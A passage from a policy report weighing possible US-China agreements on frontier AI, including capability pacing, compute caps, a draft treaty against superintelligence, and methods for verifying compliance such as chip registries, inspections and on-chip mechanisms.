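| Common practice for tests before release | Some time before each release and some secrecy about its methods | Scott Bessent expected an exchange; no result is public |
| Protocol to keep dangerous models from non-state actors | Money for security, and perhaps the freedom to publish powerful models | Bessent described one in May; the September summit texts promise only a dialogue and a channel |
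| Red lines on specific capabilities | Particular tools, such as AI for attacking power grids | None beyond the Lima statement on nuclear weapons |
| Agreed pacing of the frontier | Speed, and the chance to pull further ahead | Proposals from American companies |
| Caps on training compute | Every model larger than the cap | No international cap |
| A halt to work towards superintelligence | The most powerful future systems, much AI research and some control over data centres | A draft treaty by researchers |

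### Tests, theft and red lines

Governments give up little by adopting common testing practices, because each still decides what its companies may release. MacCarthy and Schonander want the two governments to exchange testing methods but leave release restrictions until they trust each other more. Testing might delay each release by a few weeks. Sharing methods also carries a risk, because a rival that knows how a government tests models can work out what it might miss.

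Bessent's protocol would apply to terrorists, criminals and other non-state groups. These groups can steal a model's weights (the numbers that make up a trained model), download published weights, or use a company's service under a false name. Neither government gains when criminals steal a model, so both should favour better security, but security is expensive. Belfield (2024), in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, noted that no AI company had yet reached the third of five security levels defined by the research organisation RAND, at which a company could probably stop criminal syndicates and disloyal staff.

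Published weights are a harder problem, because no government can recall the copies. MacCarthy and Schonander say that almost all Chinese models are open source, which helps China embed them in technology at home and abroad. The Trump administration's AI Action Plan of July 2025 also encourages open models, for their "geostrategic value". A ban on publishing powerful models would therefore hurt China more than the United States, but a protocol without any rule on publication would not cover the easiest way for them to spread. As a reasonable compromise, each government could test whether a model helps with biological weapons or cyberattacks before its developer publishes the weights, and decide for itself how to act on the result.

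Red lines would prohibit particular capabilities or uses. A model that can find flaws in software helps defenders repair them and attackers exploit them, so banning that capability would take away a defensive tool that both countries want. They could instead keep the tool and ban certain uses, such as attacking hospitals, but each would learn that the other had broken the ban only after an attack.

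### Pacing the frontier

Pacing means that the leading developers stop at agreed points until their safety work catches up. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, proposed such limits for the whole industry in an essay of 22 November 2026 (Stanciuc 2026, *OpenAI's chief scientist calls for industry-wide limits on AI models*). Eight days later, OpenAI's chief executive Sam Altman and president Greg Brockman took up the idea in the company's *People must remain in control of the future*. They want to limit how far superintelligence may exceed human ability. The limits could loosen as safety methods improve, and a developer would have to show that it had enough safeguards before passing each threshold.

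The post doesn't set the first limit, name anyone to check compliance or provide for penalties, according to *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* (Constantin, 2026). In a short commentary, *People must remain in control of the future* (2026), Downes calls the proposal a fancy way of saying "there are no limits". That is a little harsh, because Altman and Brockman would tie the first threshold to a real condition, whether people can still monitor what models do. But Downes will be close to right if each company decides for itself whether it has met that condition.

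OpenAI would measure progress by perplexity, which shows how well a model predicts text. A language model gives a probability to every possible next fragment of a word. Its loss is the average of −log *q*, where *q* is the probability it gave to the fragment that came next, and its perplexity is the exponential of that loss. A model with a perplexity of 2 is as uncertain, on average, as if it were choosing between two equally likely fragments. The Rupture Brief's *OpenAI's Chief Scientist Wants Rival Labs to Agree on a Stopping Point* (2026) reported that OpenAI's loss was about 0.99 with GPT-3.5 and that models began to solve open mathematical problems at about 0.76. If these losses use natural logarithms, perplexity fell from about 2.7 to 2.1.

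Anthropic's chief science officer replied on 4 December in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026). He published his company's loss curve and welcomed work on shared measures, but argued that loss misses much of what makes a model capable. Loss describes a model after pretraining, when it has learned to predict text, and before reinforcement learning, when developers reward it for good answers. The Rupture Brief uses his figures to compare two OpenAI models, GPT-4o and o1. Their losses are almost the same, near 0.904, so a limit based on loss would have treated them alike, but they score 127 and 142.5 on an index of capability.

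Kaplan also thinks loss is easy to game. A developer close to the limit could stop pretraining just short of it and put the remaining effort into reinforcement learning, which he thinks "may be a more dangerous path". It could also measure its models on text that is harder to predict, to make them appear weaker. These objections are convincing against a limit that uses loss alone. But Kaplan says Pachocki proposed limits based on loss "and other measurements", so the two may disagree less than their essays suggest.

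Governments would find the measure harder to share than companies do. OpenAI and Anthropic each calculate loss on their own private code, so even their figures aren't comparable. The result also depends on how a developer divides text into fragments, because longer fragments are harder to guess. An American and a Chinese laboratory would need a common test text that neither had trained on, and someone both trusted to keep it secret. *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (Mowshowitz, 2026) also quotes Pachocki acknowledging that publishing the figures shows competitors where OpenAI stands. A government would be at least as reluctant to reveal this to a military rival.

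### Choosing something to count

A limit has to restrict something measurable, because the danger governments fear is too vague to inspect for. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* defines superintelligence as AI that "could plan and successfully execute the destruction of humanity", which nobody can safely test for. A usable limit has to apply before anyone has built such a system, and both sides have to get the same answer when they measure the restricted quantity, but every candidate quantity has a weakness.

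| Quantity | Why use it | What goes wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Training compute | Developers know it in advance, and large amounts need large data centres | Better methods produce stronger models from the same compute |
| Loss or perplexity | It falls when methods improve, even if compute doesn't rise | It leaves out reinforcement learning and depends on the text |
| Scores on tests of dangerous abilities | They come closest to the danger itself | They arrive after training, and a developer can hide a model's full ability |
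| AI's share of AI research | It gives warning that progress may speed up | Companies have to define and report it themselves |
| Division of compute between projects | It shows what a developer is working on | Companies can relabel projects |

The last two come from Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*, which also proposes tracking how well people oversee AI agents. Both seem more useful as warning signs than as limits, because a rule that AI may do no more than half of a company's research would lead to disputes over what counts as half.

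Governments would rather regulate capabilities directly, but Belfield explains that they have usually chosen compute because they often learn what a model can do only after its developer has trained or even released it. By 2024 a threshold of 10²⁶ operations had become a common trigger for extra scrutiny. Joe Biden used it in an executive order that Donald Trump later revoked. Belfield warned that compute thresholds would make much less sense if algorithms improved significantly or developers learned to spread training across many sites. A researcher at the evaluation group METR, whom Mowshowitz quotes, prefers perplexity to compute because much of the recent acceleration seems to come from using compute more efficiently.

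Compute still looks like the least bad thing to limit in an agreement between rivals. A government can count chips and measure a data centre's electricity supply without asking its rival what a model can do. But a cap on compute weakens every year unless the parties lower it or also restrict research.

### A draft treaty against superintelligence

The draft agreement of November 2025 would limit both the development and the spread of powerful models. It was written by staff at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, an American organisation that thinks superintelligence built with anything like current methods would probably cause human extinction. Under the draft, the United States and China would lead a coalition and form its initial Executive Council, which would act only by consensus.

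The draft bans any training run above 10²⁴ operations. For runs between 10²² and that ceiling, American and Chinese inspectors at the site must both give written approval, and the developer may use only listed techniques. Smaller runs need no permission. People may keep using models trained before the agreement, but may not give any of them more than 10²³ operations of further training.

GPT-4, released in 2023, took about 2 × 10²⁵ operations to train, 20 times the proposed ceiling, and by mid-2025 developers had trained between 50 and 100 models above that ceiling. The proposal sets the figure low to allow for improvements in methods expected before any treaty takes effect, and because nobody can predict which size of model will be dangerous.

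Within 120 days, every group of chips with more computing power than 16 Nvidia H100s would have to be in a declared and monitored facility. Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025, so the rule would affect few hobbyists. The threshold is meant to fit the training limits. Sixteen H100s would take about a week to perform 10²² operations and two years to perform 10²⁴, so someone with an undeclared cluster could train a small model, but training a prohibited one would be impractical.

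That calculation depends on methods staying the same. According to the draft, the compute needed for a given level of ability has been falling about threefold a year. After three years at that rate, the 16 chips could do in 27 days what now takes them two years. The draft therefore restricts research into more efficient ways of training general-purpose AI, training across scattered sites, and better AI chips. Work on medical diagnosis, climate models and other specific applications could continue. Parties would have to ban funding, publishing and even teaching the prohibited research. This would probably be the most unpopular part of the treaty, particularly in universities, but without it a compute cap would soon do little to limit AI capabilities.

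A government accused of a violation would have 36 hours to acknowledge the complaint and five days to explain itself. If this did not resolve the complaint, the other parties could impose sanctions. As a last resort, they could take "protective actions" against members or non-members. These could include cyber sabotage, seizing chips and military strikes on data centres. The parties would promise in advance not to treat a justified strike as aggression.

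These provisions could be effective against a smaller country, but much less so between the two leading powers. Because the council needs consensus, either power could block a finding against itself or an inspection of a suspected site. China is unlikely to accept that a clause it once signed makes an American strike on a Chinese data centre lawful, and the United States is unlikely to accept the reverse. There would also be very little time to respond to a violation. By the proposal's figures, a data centre with 100,000 H100s could pass the 10²⁴ ceiling in under three hours and complete a run a hundred times larger in about 12 days. Destroying existing chips might delay a violator by a decade or more, but the proposal would keep them so that people can continue using current AI services.

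A country could leave with a year's notice, but would first have to hand over or disable its large chip clusters and its equipment for making advanced chips. After leaving, it would still be subject to protective actions. Neither power seems likely to comply with these terms if it decides to leave.

The authors don't expect governments to sign such a treaty soon, but they describe a possible path in six stages. After an opening declaration, the two governments would set up secure channels, notify each other of large training runs and exchange confidential reports each year on their most important systems. Next they would negotiate limits and test ways of checking them, then bring the full treaty into force. During the halt, which might last decades, researchers would work on making superintelligence safe. Only in the last stage would anyone build it.

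The notification and reporting stages are useful even to a government that rejects the rest of the treaty. The draft treaty came with a warning that once AI could do a substantial part of AI research, governments would have to control how people run existing models as well as how they train new ones. Anthropic now says that AI systems have begun to automate more of the work of building their successors, so a treaty written today would probably need more intrusive controls than the draft.

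### The problem of unequal positions

Negotiators who agree completely about the danger of powerful models can still disagree about where to cap training compute, because every cap favors one side. Suppose the leading country's largest model took 100 units of compute to train and its rival's took 40. A cap of 100 would let the rival catch up while the leader could not train anything larger. Under a cap of 40, the leader would keep its advantage permanently if it could go on using its existing model, but would lose that advantage if it had to retire the model.

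Both sides could feel cheated by the draft treaty. The United States could keep using its strongest existing models, while China could not train equally strong ones. Yet the paper proposing the treaty acknowledges that it would give up the American lead, because an advantage in chips and talent would no longer produce better models. The paper estimated in 2025 that if the United States paused alone, the nearest Chinese company would catch up in about six months. If only the United States and China paused, a third country would probably catch up within a couple of years, so both also have to worry about losing ground to others.

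A treaty could set different limits for each side, as the Washington Naval Treaty did for battleships, but one government would then have to acknowledge in writing that it is inferior. The leading country could instead offer something in exchange, such as access to chips. Belfield suggests allowing only countries with certified rules for frontier models to import the most advanced chips. This might attract countries with no other source, but China makes some AI chips of its own and would probably see the plan as a way to make American export controls permanent. In Belfield's accompanying proposal for a joint AI project led by the United States, agreements with adversaries come in the final phase, after Washington and its allies have built their system.

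Each side therefore has grounds to suspect that the other's safety terms are about competition. MacCarthy and Schonander expect China to see any pressure on its open models as an attempt to hold back its industry. In June 2026 the US government ordered Anthropic to restrict foreign access to its two most powerful models, and in mid-July it still limited the stronger one, Mythos 5, to approved American users. Officials in Beijing must find it hard to distinguish restrictions meant to keep models from dangerous people from an effort to keep them from China. Americans can reply that a country that is behind has the most to gain from a pause.

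Both suspicions can be justified even when the danger is real, since a rule may prevent accidents and help one competitor at the same time. Either government can test a rule by asking whether it would still propose it if it were in the other's position. A rule against leaving model weights poorly guarded passes this test easily, but Chris McGuire's combination of limits mainly on China and tighter controls on its chips does not.

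### Restraint without a signed deal

A government could avoid this bargaining by acting alone. Patell and Guest propose a policy they call restraint, in which the United States would convince its rivals that it would not use powerful AI to threaten their survival, even if it could. Other countries may fear that AI will give the United States a decisive strategic advantage, meaning the power to get its way in every field indefinitely. Such an advantage may not be technically possible, but a government that thinks it is might attack first.

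One way to make the promise believable is to increase the penalty for breaking it. A US president could publicly pledge to respect other countries' sovereignty, so that breaking the pledge would damage the country's reputation. Patell and Guest doubt that this would be enough. American voters might not punish a leader for breaking a promise to an adversary if the country gained from it, and a state with overwhelming power might no longer need its reputation. Consequences that seem serious today may be trivial to a country that AI has made vastly richer and stronger, a general difficulty that Patell and Guest call the power-shift problem.

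The alternative is to make the hostile act difficult or impossible, which they call a foreclosure guarantee. Less ambitious steps include writing respect for sovereignty into the documents that set out how AI models should behave, and changing who within the government may use the most powerful systems and by what process. The United States accepted similar reasoning at times during the Cold War, when it arranged its nuclear forces for stability instead of for the best chance of winning a war.

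Restraint is more likely to prevent an attack when the rival is unsure about the threat. Suppose Chinese leaders see a 50 per cent chance that a decisive advantage is possible, a 60 per cent chance that the United States would get it first, and a 40 per cent chance that it would then use it against China. Multiplying these gives a danger of 12 per cent. If American restraint halves the last figure, the danger falls to 6 per cent, and leaders who would attack only if it were above 10 per cent would hold back. If the leaders were certain of the first two points, the same restraint would reduce the danger from 40 to 20 per cent, and they would still attack. These numbers are invented, but they illustrate why Patell and Guest think restraint could work in realistic conditions even though it fails in the hardest case.

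A great advantage of restraint is that nobody needs to agree on a cap, a measure or a ratio. But it limits only what a government would do with powerful AI, so American companies would keep developing it at the same speed and the risk of losing control of it would not change. The type-shift problem would also remain, because a rival would have to rely on the intentions of future presidents.

### Whether limits would reduce fear

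The strongest argument for a limit is that it doesn't depend on either country's intentions. If both countries stay below a threshold, and each can check that the other is complying, Chinese leaders have less reason to fear what a later American president might do with a decisive advantage, because the United States won't have one. Americans gain the same protection against a sudden Chinese advance. In the example above, a cap reduces the 60 per cent chance that the United States gains a decisive advantage first, for as long as the cap holds. Patell and Guest note that researchers disagree widely about how likely a preventive war is. Even if war is unlikely, fear of a decisive lead could push governments to shorten tests and build faster.

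The argument against a cap is that negotiating one could worsen rivalry long before it takes effect. The draft treaty would allow models trained before its start date, so each side would have a reason to finish its largest training runs during the talks. Both sides would also have to state openly who is ahead and by how much. If the talks failed, each government could tell its public that the other had wanted superiority all along.

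No two governments have tried to negotiate a cap on AI development, so this judgement rests more on incentives than on evidence. The drawbacks begin with the talks, but most of the benefits come only if an agreement takes effect and lasts. That is a good reason to start with rules that apply equally to both countries, whichever is ahead, such as guarding weights, testing before publication and giving notice of large training runs. Thresholds tied to safety, like those in the OpenAI proposal, seem a better next step than a fixed cap, because a country could pass them once it had shown that it could monitor its models. They would stop the leader first, so accepting them would be a sacrifice for Washington. By Kydd's reasoning about costly signals, that sacrifice would also make them more reassuring to Beijing than a cap that mainly held China back.

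## How compliance could be checked

A safety threshold would reassure Beijing only if Chinese officials could tell whether an American developer had stopped at it. Verification is how parties to an agreement check that the others are keeping it. Governments demand it because they fear cheating, but they often refuse to submit to it because inspectors might learn about more than compliance.

### Why states refuse inspectors

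In *Why Arms Control Is So Rare*, Coe and Vaynman (2019) argue that rivals fail to agree on arms control because inspections open enough to prove compliance can also show an enemy what to attack. Two rivals that both arm often end up poorer but no stronger relative to each other, so they should prefer to agree on the same balance and save the money. Fear of secret cheating doesn't seem enough to explain why they don't, since letting inspectors go anywhere would remove that fear and cost very little compared with an arms race.

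In their model, one state may arm in secret and the other tries to detect it. Leaving out the discounting of future payoffs, the first state has no reason to cheat if

[*s* + *m*(1 − *s*)] × *V* ≥ *sG* − *c*

Here *s* is the chance that secret arming succeeds in a given period, and *m* is the chance that monitoring catches an attempt that hasn't yet succeeded. *V* is the most the deal can offer for compliance, *G* is the gain from having the new weapons, and *c* is the cost of trying. The left side is what a cheat expects to lose, since a successful attempt also becomes known and ends the deal.

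Suppose *V* is 10, *G* is 40 and *c* is 1. If secret arming has a 20 per cent chance of success, monitoring must catch at least 62.5 per cent of attempts. If the chance of success rises to 25 per cent, monitoring must catch about 87 per cent. But the state that admits inspectors can accept only so much monitoring before its rival learns enough to profit from attacking it. If the most it can accept would catch 70 per cent of attempts, the two states can make a deal in the first case but not in the second. If inspections revealed nothing except whether a state was complying, the two states could always make a deal, however tempting it was to cheat.

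An AI pause would move from the first case towards the second, because the longer it lasted, the less time a secret effort would need to succeed. In Gan's illustrative scenario, cooperation is worthwhile for about 19 months. Verified safety research by both countries extends this to 25.5 months, and halving the cost of monitoring extends it to 31.8.

After the 1991 Gulf War, the United States wanted inspectors to enter Saddam Hussein's palaces and the offices of a security agency that had hidden Iraq's weapons programmes. The same agency protected Saddam, and the CIA had penetrated earlier inspection teams while the US government was encouraging his overthrow. He obstructed the inspections even after suspending the programmes, and American officials concluded that he was hiding weapons. Between the world wars, the great powers limited battleships, which spies could see in the shipyards, but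 not aircraft or armies. Britain opposed the inspections needed to enforce limits on aircraft and armies, partly because inspectors would have discovered how low its stocks of war material were.

In the 1980s, the United States proposed inspecting Soviet missile sites at any time and place, then realised that it couldn't accept Soviet inspectors on those terms. The negotiators of the 1987 treaty on intermediate-range missiles settled for narrower access. At one factory, a sensor would show whether a departing missile was the banned type without revealing the design of the others.

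The three contests account for almost 40 per cent of the world's military spending over two centuries, but they may not be typical of failed negotiations. Political judgement also affects how dangerous an inspection seems. Soviet leaders accepted inspectors partly because they had decided that their generals were hiding incompetence more than protecting military secrets. According to New Books Network's summary, Jane Vaynman's *Enemies in Agreement* (2026) argues that leadership changes and other domestic upheavals can make arms control possible. A government that refuses inspectors today may therefore accept them later, even if the technology hasn't changed.

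### Where AI fits

Some technologies make the trade-off worse. Vaynman and Volpe (2023), in *Dual Use Deception*, ask how easily an observer can tell a technology's military use from its civilian use, and how widely armed forces and the economy use it. If the two uses are hard to tell apart, inspectors have to look more closely, and if the technology is widely used, a close look reveals many other secrets.

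| | Few uses | Many uses |
|---|---|---|
| Military use is easy to recognise | Long-range missiles since the 1970s: agreements with few obstacles to checking | Warships, aircraft and tanks: agreements that rely on intelligence or restricted inspections |
| Military use looks civilian | Nuclear material: agreements with intrusive inspections | Cyber weapons, drones and, since the 1970s, space weapons: almost no agreements |

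Vaynman and Volpe tested this on 24 technologies, counting some more than once because they changed over time. Five of the 29 cases fall in the bottom-right box, which they call the "dead zone". The only agreement there is the Biological Weapons Convention, which has major verification problems. Talks on anti-satellite weapons show why agreement is hard in such cases. The Soviet Union wanted to count the American Space Shuttle as a weapon because it could wreck satellites as well as repair them. The Americans refused, but had no good way to prove that the shuttle was harmless. They also feared that inspections would expose military and commercial secrets.

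Vaynman and Volpe place AI in the dead zone and expect the obstacles to controlling it to be insurmountable. They draw on only five cases, and worsening superpower relations may also have affected some of the space talks. Still, their conclusion seems right for military AI, because software that finds cars in photographs can also find tanks, and inspecting its code may reveal how other weapons work.

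The argument is weaker for large training runs, because a cap on them doesn't require anyone to separate military from civilian models. Coe and Vaynman mention a similar option for the 1920s, when the great powers could have banned all motor vehicles. That would have been easier to check than a ban on military ones, but very costly for their economies. A compute cap would likewise prevent some useful civilian models, but inspectors would only need to check the size of each training run.

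Technologies can also leave the dead zone, or at least become easier to recognise. In the early 1960s, Soviet space rockets and nuclear missiles used the same boosters and launch sites. By the early 1970s, the missiles were in silos, and American analysts could easily tell them from space rockets. Governments could make AI somewhat easier to monitor by requiring all large groups of chips to be kept in declared data centres. But a single data centre might hold several companies' models, their customers' files and some defence work, so inspections could still expose many secrets.

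### Finding the chips

A government could break a compute limit either by misreporting what its known data centres are doing or by using secret chips. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) proposes six largely independent layers of checks, so that if a government evades one, another may catch it. The layers are security features in chips, taps on the data passing between chips, physical sensors, whistleblowers, interviews and national intelligence. Satellites and ordinary inspections would support them. The readiness column below is a judgement based on that paper, *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024) and research from 2026.

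| Method | What it shows | What can stay secret | Readiness in late 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chip registry | Chips' owners and locations | What the chips compute | Feasible for new chips, incomplete for old ones |
| Satellites and power records | Large buildings, cooling and electricity use | Everything inside | Usable now for large sites |
| Data-centre inspection | Number of chips and how they are connected | Models, data and code | Usable once governments allow access |
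| On-chip mechanisms | A chip's location or a signed record of its work | Models and data, if the chip is secure | Early versions exist, but a state could probably defeat them |
| Taps and sensors | Data traffic, power use and heat | Most content, if both sides trust the devices | Research |
| Partial re-computation | Whether training records are genuine | Models and data, inside a guarded facility | Research |
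| Interviews and whistleblowers | What staff know about violations | Subjects outside the agreed questions | Usable now, with uncertain results |
| National intelligence | Whatever spies and intercepts find | Whatever the inspected state can protect | In use |

A chip registry would follow each AI chip from the factory to its destruction. Owners would report where their chips are, and inspectors would check a random sample. This is practical because few companies can make the chips. ASML makes all the machines that print the most advanced chips, TSMC makes almost all advanced logic chips, and three companies make the high-speed memory. Belfield notes that controlled nuclear goods have between 6 and 59 manufacturers each, whereas only one to three companies carry out many of the steps in making AI chips.

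The main weakness of a chip registry is chips already in use. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) reports that the research group Epoch AI traced 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million frontier AI chips to the companies that own them. Another 1.12 million are in a category for China, and 3.36 million belong to smaller or unknown owners. Koopmanschap and Barten think investigators could trace many of these too, which would leave about a million unaccounted for. A registry would also need access to China's own chip factories, since foreign suppliers' sales records don't cover their output.

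Satellites can be used to look for the missing chips without anyone's permission. A data centre with 10,000 Nvidia H100s draws about 10 megawatts and needs large cooling towers, which are unusual on a building of its size. One researcher's classifier recognised every data centre above 10 megawatts in its sample but missed all four below that level. The cooling equipment for 1,000 chips looks like a supermarket's, and a hundred chips fit in a 12-metre container. Data centres are also hard to identify from power records, because smelters, paper mills and cryptocurrency mines use electricity day and night too.

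Deliberate concealment makes compliance harder to check. Koopmanschap and Barten can't rule out hidden sites with 10,000 to 100,000 H100s, although the largest would be difficult to hide. Searching for smaller sites could produce many false alarms. The world has somewhere between 1,325 and 30,000 data centres with the power of at least 1,000 H100s. A method that wrongly flagged 1 per cent of them would produce between 13 and 300 false suspicions, and any of these could become a diplomatic dispute.

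### Checking what known chips do

Inspectors inside a data centre can count the chips and install cameras to make sure none leave. Scher and Thiergart say governments could start this immediately if they allowed access. They also suggest that inspectors could prevent large training runs by letting groups of, say, 128 chips exchange data quickly among themselves but only slowly with other groups. The slow connections could carry text to users, but not the constant updates that thousands of chips must share to train one model. Inspectors wouldn't have to see any code. A developer might get around the limit by finding a training method that needs less communication.

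The visits would still reveal a building's layout, power supply and defences, which could help someone plan an attack. Washington would probably also learn more from them than Beijing would, because American permits, company documents and news reports already describe many US data centres. Coe and Vaynman suggest using a third party that reports only whether a state is complying. But both governments would have to trust it not to pass on secrets, and the CIA's use of the Iraq inspections gives Beijing good reason for distrust.

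On-chip mechanisms could reduce the need for visits. A chip could prove its approximate location by answering a coded message from a nearby server. Signals travel at most 300 kilometres in a millisecond, so a chip that replies within two milliseconds is no more than 300 kilometres away. The method fails if someone extracts the chip's secret key, because another device can then answer from the expected place. Chips could also sign a record of each model they train and the data they use. A feature called Confidential Computing lets a chip run an agreed test on an encrypted model and reveal only the result. Britain's AI Security Institute has piloted this with Anthropic.

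Security is the obstacle. Baker and colleagues report that individual researchers with small budgets have broken leading chip companies' protections. In 2024, Intel's and AMD's versions of these features had 55 known vulnerabilities between them. A hardware flaw usually can't be repaired after manufacture, and replacing four million H100s at $30,000 each would cost $120 billion. China would also have to trust features designed in America, and the United States would have to trust Chinese chips.

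Separate devices avoid some of these problems because both sides can examine them before installation. A network tap would record a sample of the data passing between chips, while a sensor would measure their power use. If a company said its chips were idle but the sensor showed them drawing full power, inspectors would have reason to investigate. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (2026) proposes a way to record everything entering and leaving a cluster of chips, even if there is no processor that both sides trust. The method doesn't address undeclared chips. Manufacturers would have to redesign some of the hardware to allow taps between individual chips.

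Partial re-computation is a way to check whether a developer's training records are genuine. The developer saves copies of the model during training, along with the code and data used in each stretch between copies. Inspectors choose some stretches at random, repeat the training on their own chips, and check whether the result nearly matches the next saved copy. If the developer has faked 5 per cent of the stretches, inspectors who check 50 have about a 92 per cent chance of choosing at least one fake. They may still fail to detect it, because a developer can design false records to pass the test.

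Neither side will want to send its best models to the other's computers, so the re-computation would have to happen in a facility that both control. The inspecting country would supply the chips, and the inspected country would guard the exits and let out only a short answer, such as "pass" or "fail". Scher and Thiergart say such a facility would be hard to achieve. Even genuine records can't show that a developer did no other training, so inspectors would still need sensors to check how its chips were used the rest of the time.

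### Staff and spies

Whistleblower programmes and interviews need no new technology. Inspectors could regularly meet employees in private and ask a few agreed questions, such as whether the company had trained a model that it hadn't declared. Large AI projects involve many people who could report a violation. OpenAI listed 287 contributors to GPT-4, and Google DeepMind listed 1,254 for Gemini. If each of 287 people had an independent 1 per cent chance of reporting a violation, the chance of at least one report would be 94 per cent, compared with 18 per cent for 20 people.

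Those figures are probably too optimistic for a secret state project. The government would choose loyal staff and watch them closely, and the fear that stopped one person from talking would stop the others too. Baker and colleagues also warn that automation could reduce the number of people who know what a developer is doing, which matters more now that AI systems do a growing share of AI research. Construction workers, electricians and suppliers might still notice a hidden data centre, but they would know much less about what the chips were for.

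National intelligence agencies can look for every kind of violation without permission. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which inspects civilian nuclear programmes, has often learned of violations from them. But a government may be unable to show its evidence without exposing its source, so other countries have to take the accusation on trust. Intelligence can also be wrong. According to Coe and Vaynman, American agencies based their 2002 judgement that Iraq was still pursuing banned weapons almost entirely on presumption. The agencies took the lack of direct evidence as a sign that Iraq was good at hiding its activities.

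The simplest methods are the most useful for now. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) rates chip registries, physical inspections, power monitoring and supply-chain controls highly for checking a treaty, because they resemble the IAEA's existing practices. Two governments could start with these while engineers tested the more technical methods. Until those were ready, the governments would have to accept visits that might be more intrusive than they would need later, which again raises the trade-off with security.

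### How many chips a cheat would need

How good the checks must be depends on how much a country could do with the chips the checks miss. Suppose an agreement bans training runs of 10²⁶ operations or more, and a chip delivers an effective 4 × 10¹⁴ operations a second. A run of 10²⁶ operations would take about 2.9 million chip-days, so a developer with 29,000 chips could complete it in 100 days. If a country had five million chips and hid 1 per cent of them, it could complete the run on those 50,000 chips in about 58 days.

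Those 50,000 hidden chips would draw roughly 50 megawatts if each used about as much power as an H100. Satellites would probably find them if they were all in one ordinary building. A developer that could train one model across many sites could make them much harder to find by putting 1,000 chips in each of 50 buildings.

The table shows that newer chips and better algorithms make hiding easier. Its starting chip speed is cautious. Figures in the draft treaty against superintelligence imply that an H100 performs about 10¹⁵ operations a second, 2.5 times the starting speed. The table uses that higher speed for the faster chips. For better algorithms, it follows the draft in assuming that the compute needed for a given ability falls to a third each year.

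| Assumption | Chip-days needed | Chips for a 100-day run | Time with 50,000 hidden chips |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting case | 2.9 million | 29,000 | 58 days |
| Chips 2.5 times as fast | 1.2 million | 11,600 | 23 days |
| One year of better algorithms | 960,000 | 9,600 | 19 days |
| Faster chips and two years of better algorithms | 130,000 | 1,300 | 2.6 days |

In the last case, 1,300 chips would be enough, and a building with that many might look like a supermarket from above. As algorithms improved, the parties would have to keep lowering the cap and look for even smaller sites.

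Errors in measuring known chips have the same effect as hidden chips. If sensors could account for only 99 per cent of the work done by five million declared chips, the unexplained 1 per cent would amount to five million chip-days over 100 days, much more than a banned run would need. A rival might not be able to use all of that time, since it would be scattered across many sites and tasks, but inspectors couldn't rule out the possibility.

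The level of the cap matters even more. At the starting speed, a run of 10²⁷ operations would take 290,000 chips for 100 days, which would be very hard to hide. A run at the draft treaty's ceiling of 10²⁴ would take only 290 chips, enough to fill about three shipping containers. Satellites are almost useless at that scale, so the draft has to rely mainly on chip tracking, along with interviews and intelligence. Lower caps would do more to prevent dangerous models, but they are also harder to check.

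### Why military use is harder to check

Inspectors can learn little from counting chips about whether an army keeps people in charge of its weapons. Fujimoto and Benz compare the problem with the 1987 missile treaty, which banned the Soviet SS-20 but not the SS-25. The two missiles looked identical from outside, so inspectors measured the neutrons coming from their warheads. No similar instrument can detect whether a drone will wait for an operator's approval, because a drone that waits and one that doesn't may differ only in their software.

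Suppose American inspectors visit a Chinese drone unit to check a promise that an officer approves every attack on a crewed ship. They could watch an exercise in which an officer does so, but this would show only what the unit did while they watched. They could examine the software, but the code might reveal how the drone recognises ships, which would help the US Navy deceive the drone. The unit could also install a different version after the inspectors left. Even if the software always asked for approval, the officer might have orders to approve every request within a second.

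Compute limits don't help much either, because small-scale AI may be enough for narrow military purposes, as Baker and colleagues note. If a targeting model took slightly less than 10²² operations to train, 16 chips could train it in 18 days at the starting speed above, and even the draft treaty would allow this without approval. The pledge of human control over nuclear weapons would be even harder to inspect, since inspectors would need access to the command system that each government most wants to protect.

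Armed forces could build some human control into hardware. For example, a missile battery could have a firing circuit that a crew member has to close by hand, and inspectors could check this without seeing any code. But a technician might be able to bypass the switch in an afternoon. A hand-closed switch also wouldn't work for a drone that operates far from its crew.

Vaynman and Volpe suggest managing behaviour instead of capabilities when a technology is in the dead zone, as the proposed rules for uncrewed vessels would. But a state may discover the other side's violation only after the damage is done. Behavioural rules therefore suit peacetime encounters, when a first breach is likely to be minor, but offer much less protection against a surprise attack.

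### Which agreements need inspections

An agreement needs little verification if cheating brings little advantage or if the other side would notice it anyway. Regular talks and rules for encounters between ships and aircraft at sea both qualify. An incident channel mostly qualifies too, since a government that conceals an accident gains only until the victim discovers it. Governments also have their own reasons to protect powerful models from criminals, so a promise to do so can work without foreign inspectors.

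Satellites, company records and intelligence would probably be enough at first to check whether countries are giving advance notice of large training runs, because a missed notice doesn't immediately change the balance of power. An agreement to run the same tests before release is harder to check. A government could announce that a model had passed without saying how it was tested, or test a weaker version. The other side could gain some confidence by repeating the tests on the public model, though this wouldn't reveal what the developer was using internally.

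Caps on training, an agreed pace for frontier development and a halt to work on superintelligence would fail without strong verification. A party that complied while its rival cheated could fall dangerously far behind, and each party would know this before signing. Inspectors would need especially close access to verify the pace of development, because they would have to know what unreleased models can do as well as how many chips trained them.

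Pledges of human control are hard to check, and cheating on them could matter a great deal. They are most reliable when each government would keep a person in charge anyway, as both seem willing to do for the final decision to use nuclear weapons. If autonomous weapons gave one side a large advantage in a war, the other would have little reason to trust the pledge alone. The promise of restraint that Patell and Guest propose is even harder to check, because it concerns how a future government would use systems that don't yet exist.

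Governments could test ways to enforce a cap before agreeing on one. American and Chinese engineers could choose one civilian data centre in each country, count its chips, install cameras and sensors, and repeat part of the training of a harmless model. Other engineers could then try to cheat. Baker and colleagues recommend pilots and adversarial tests of this kind because designers have yet to build or stress-test many of the technologies. If the chosen sites did no military work and held no valuable models, neither government would have to reveal much to learn whether the checks work.

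## Sharing data, test results and research

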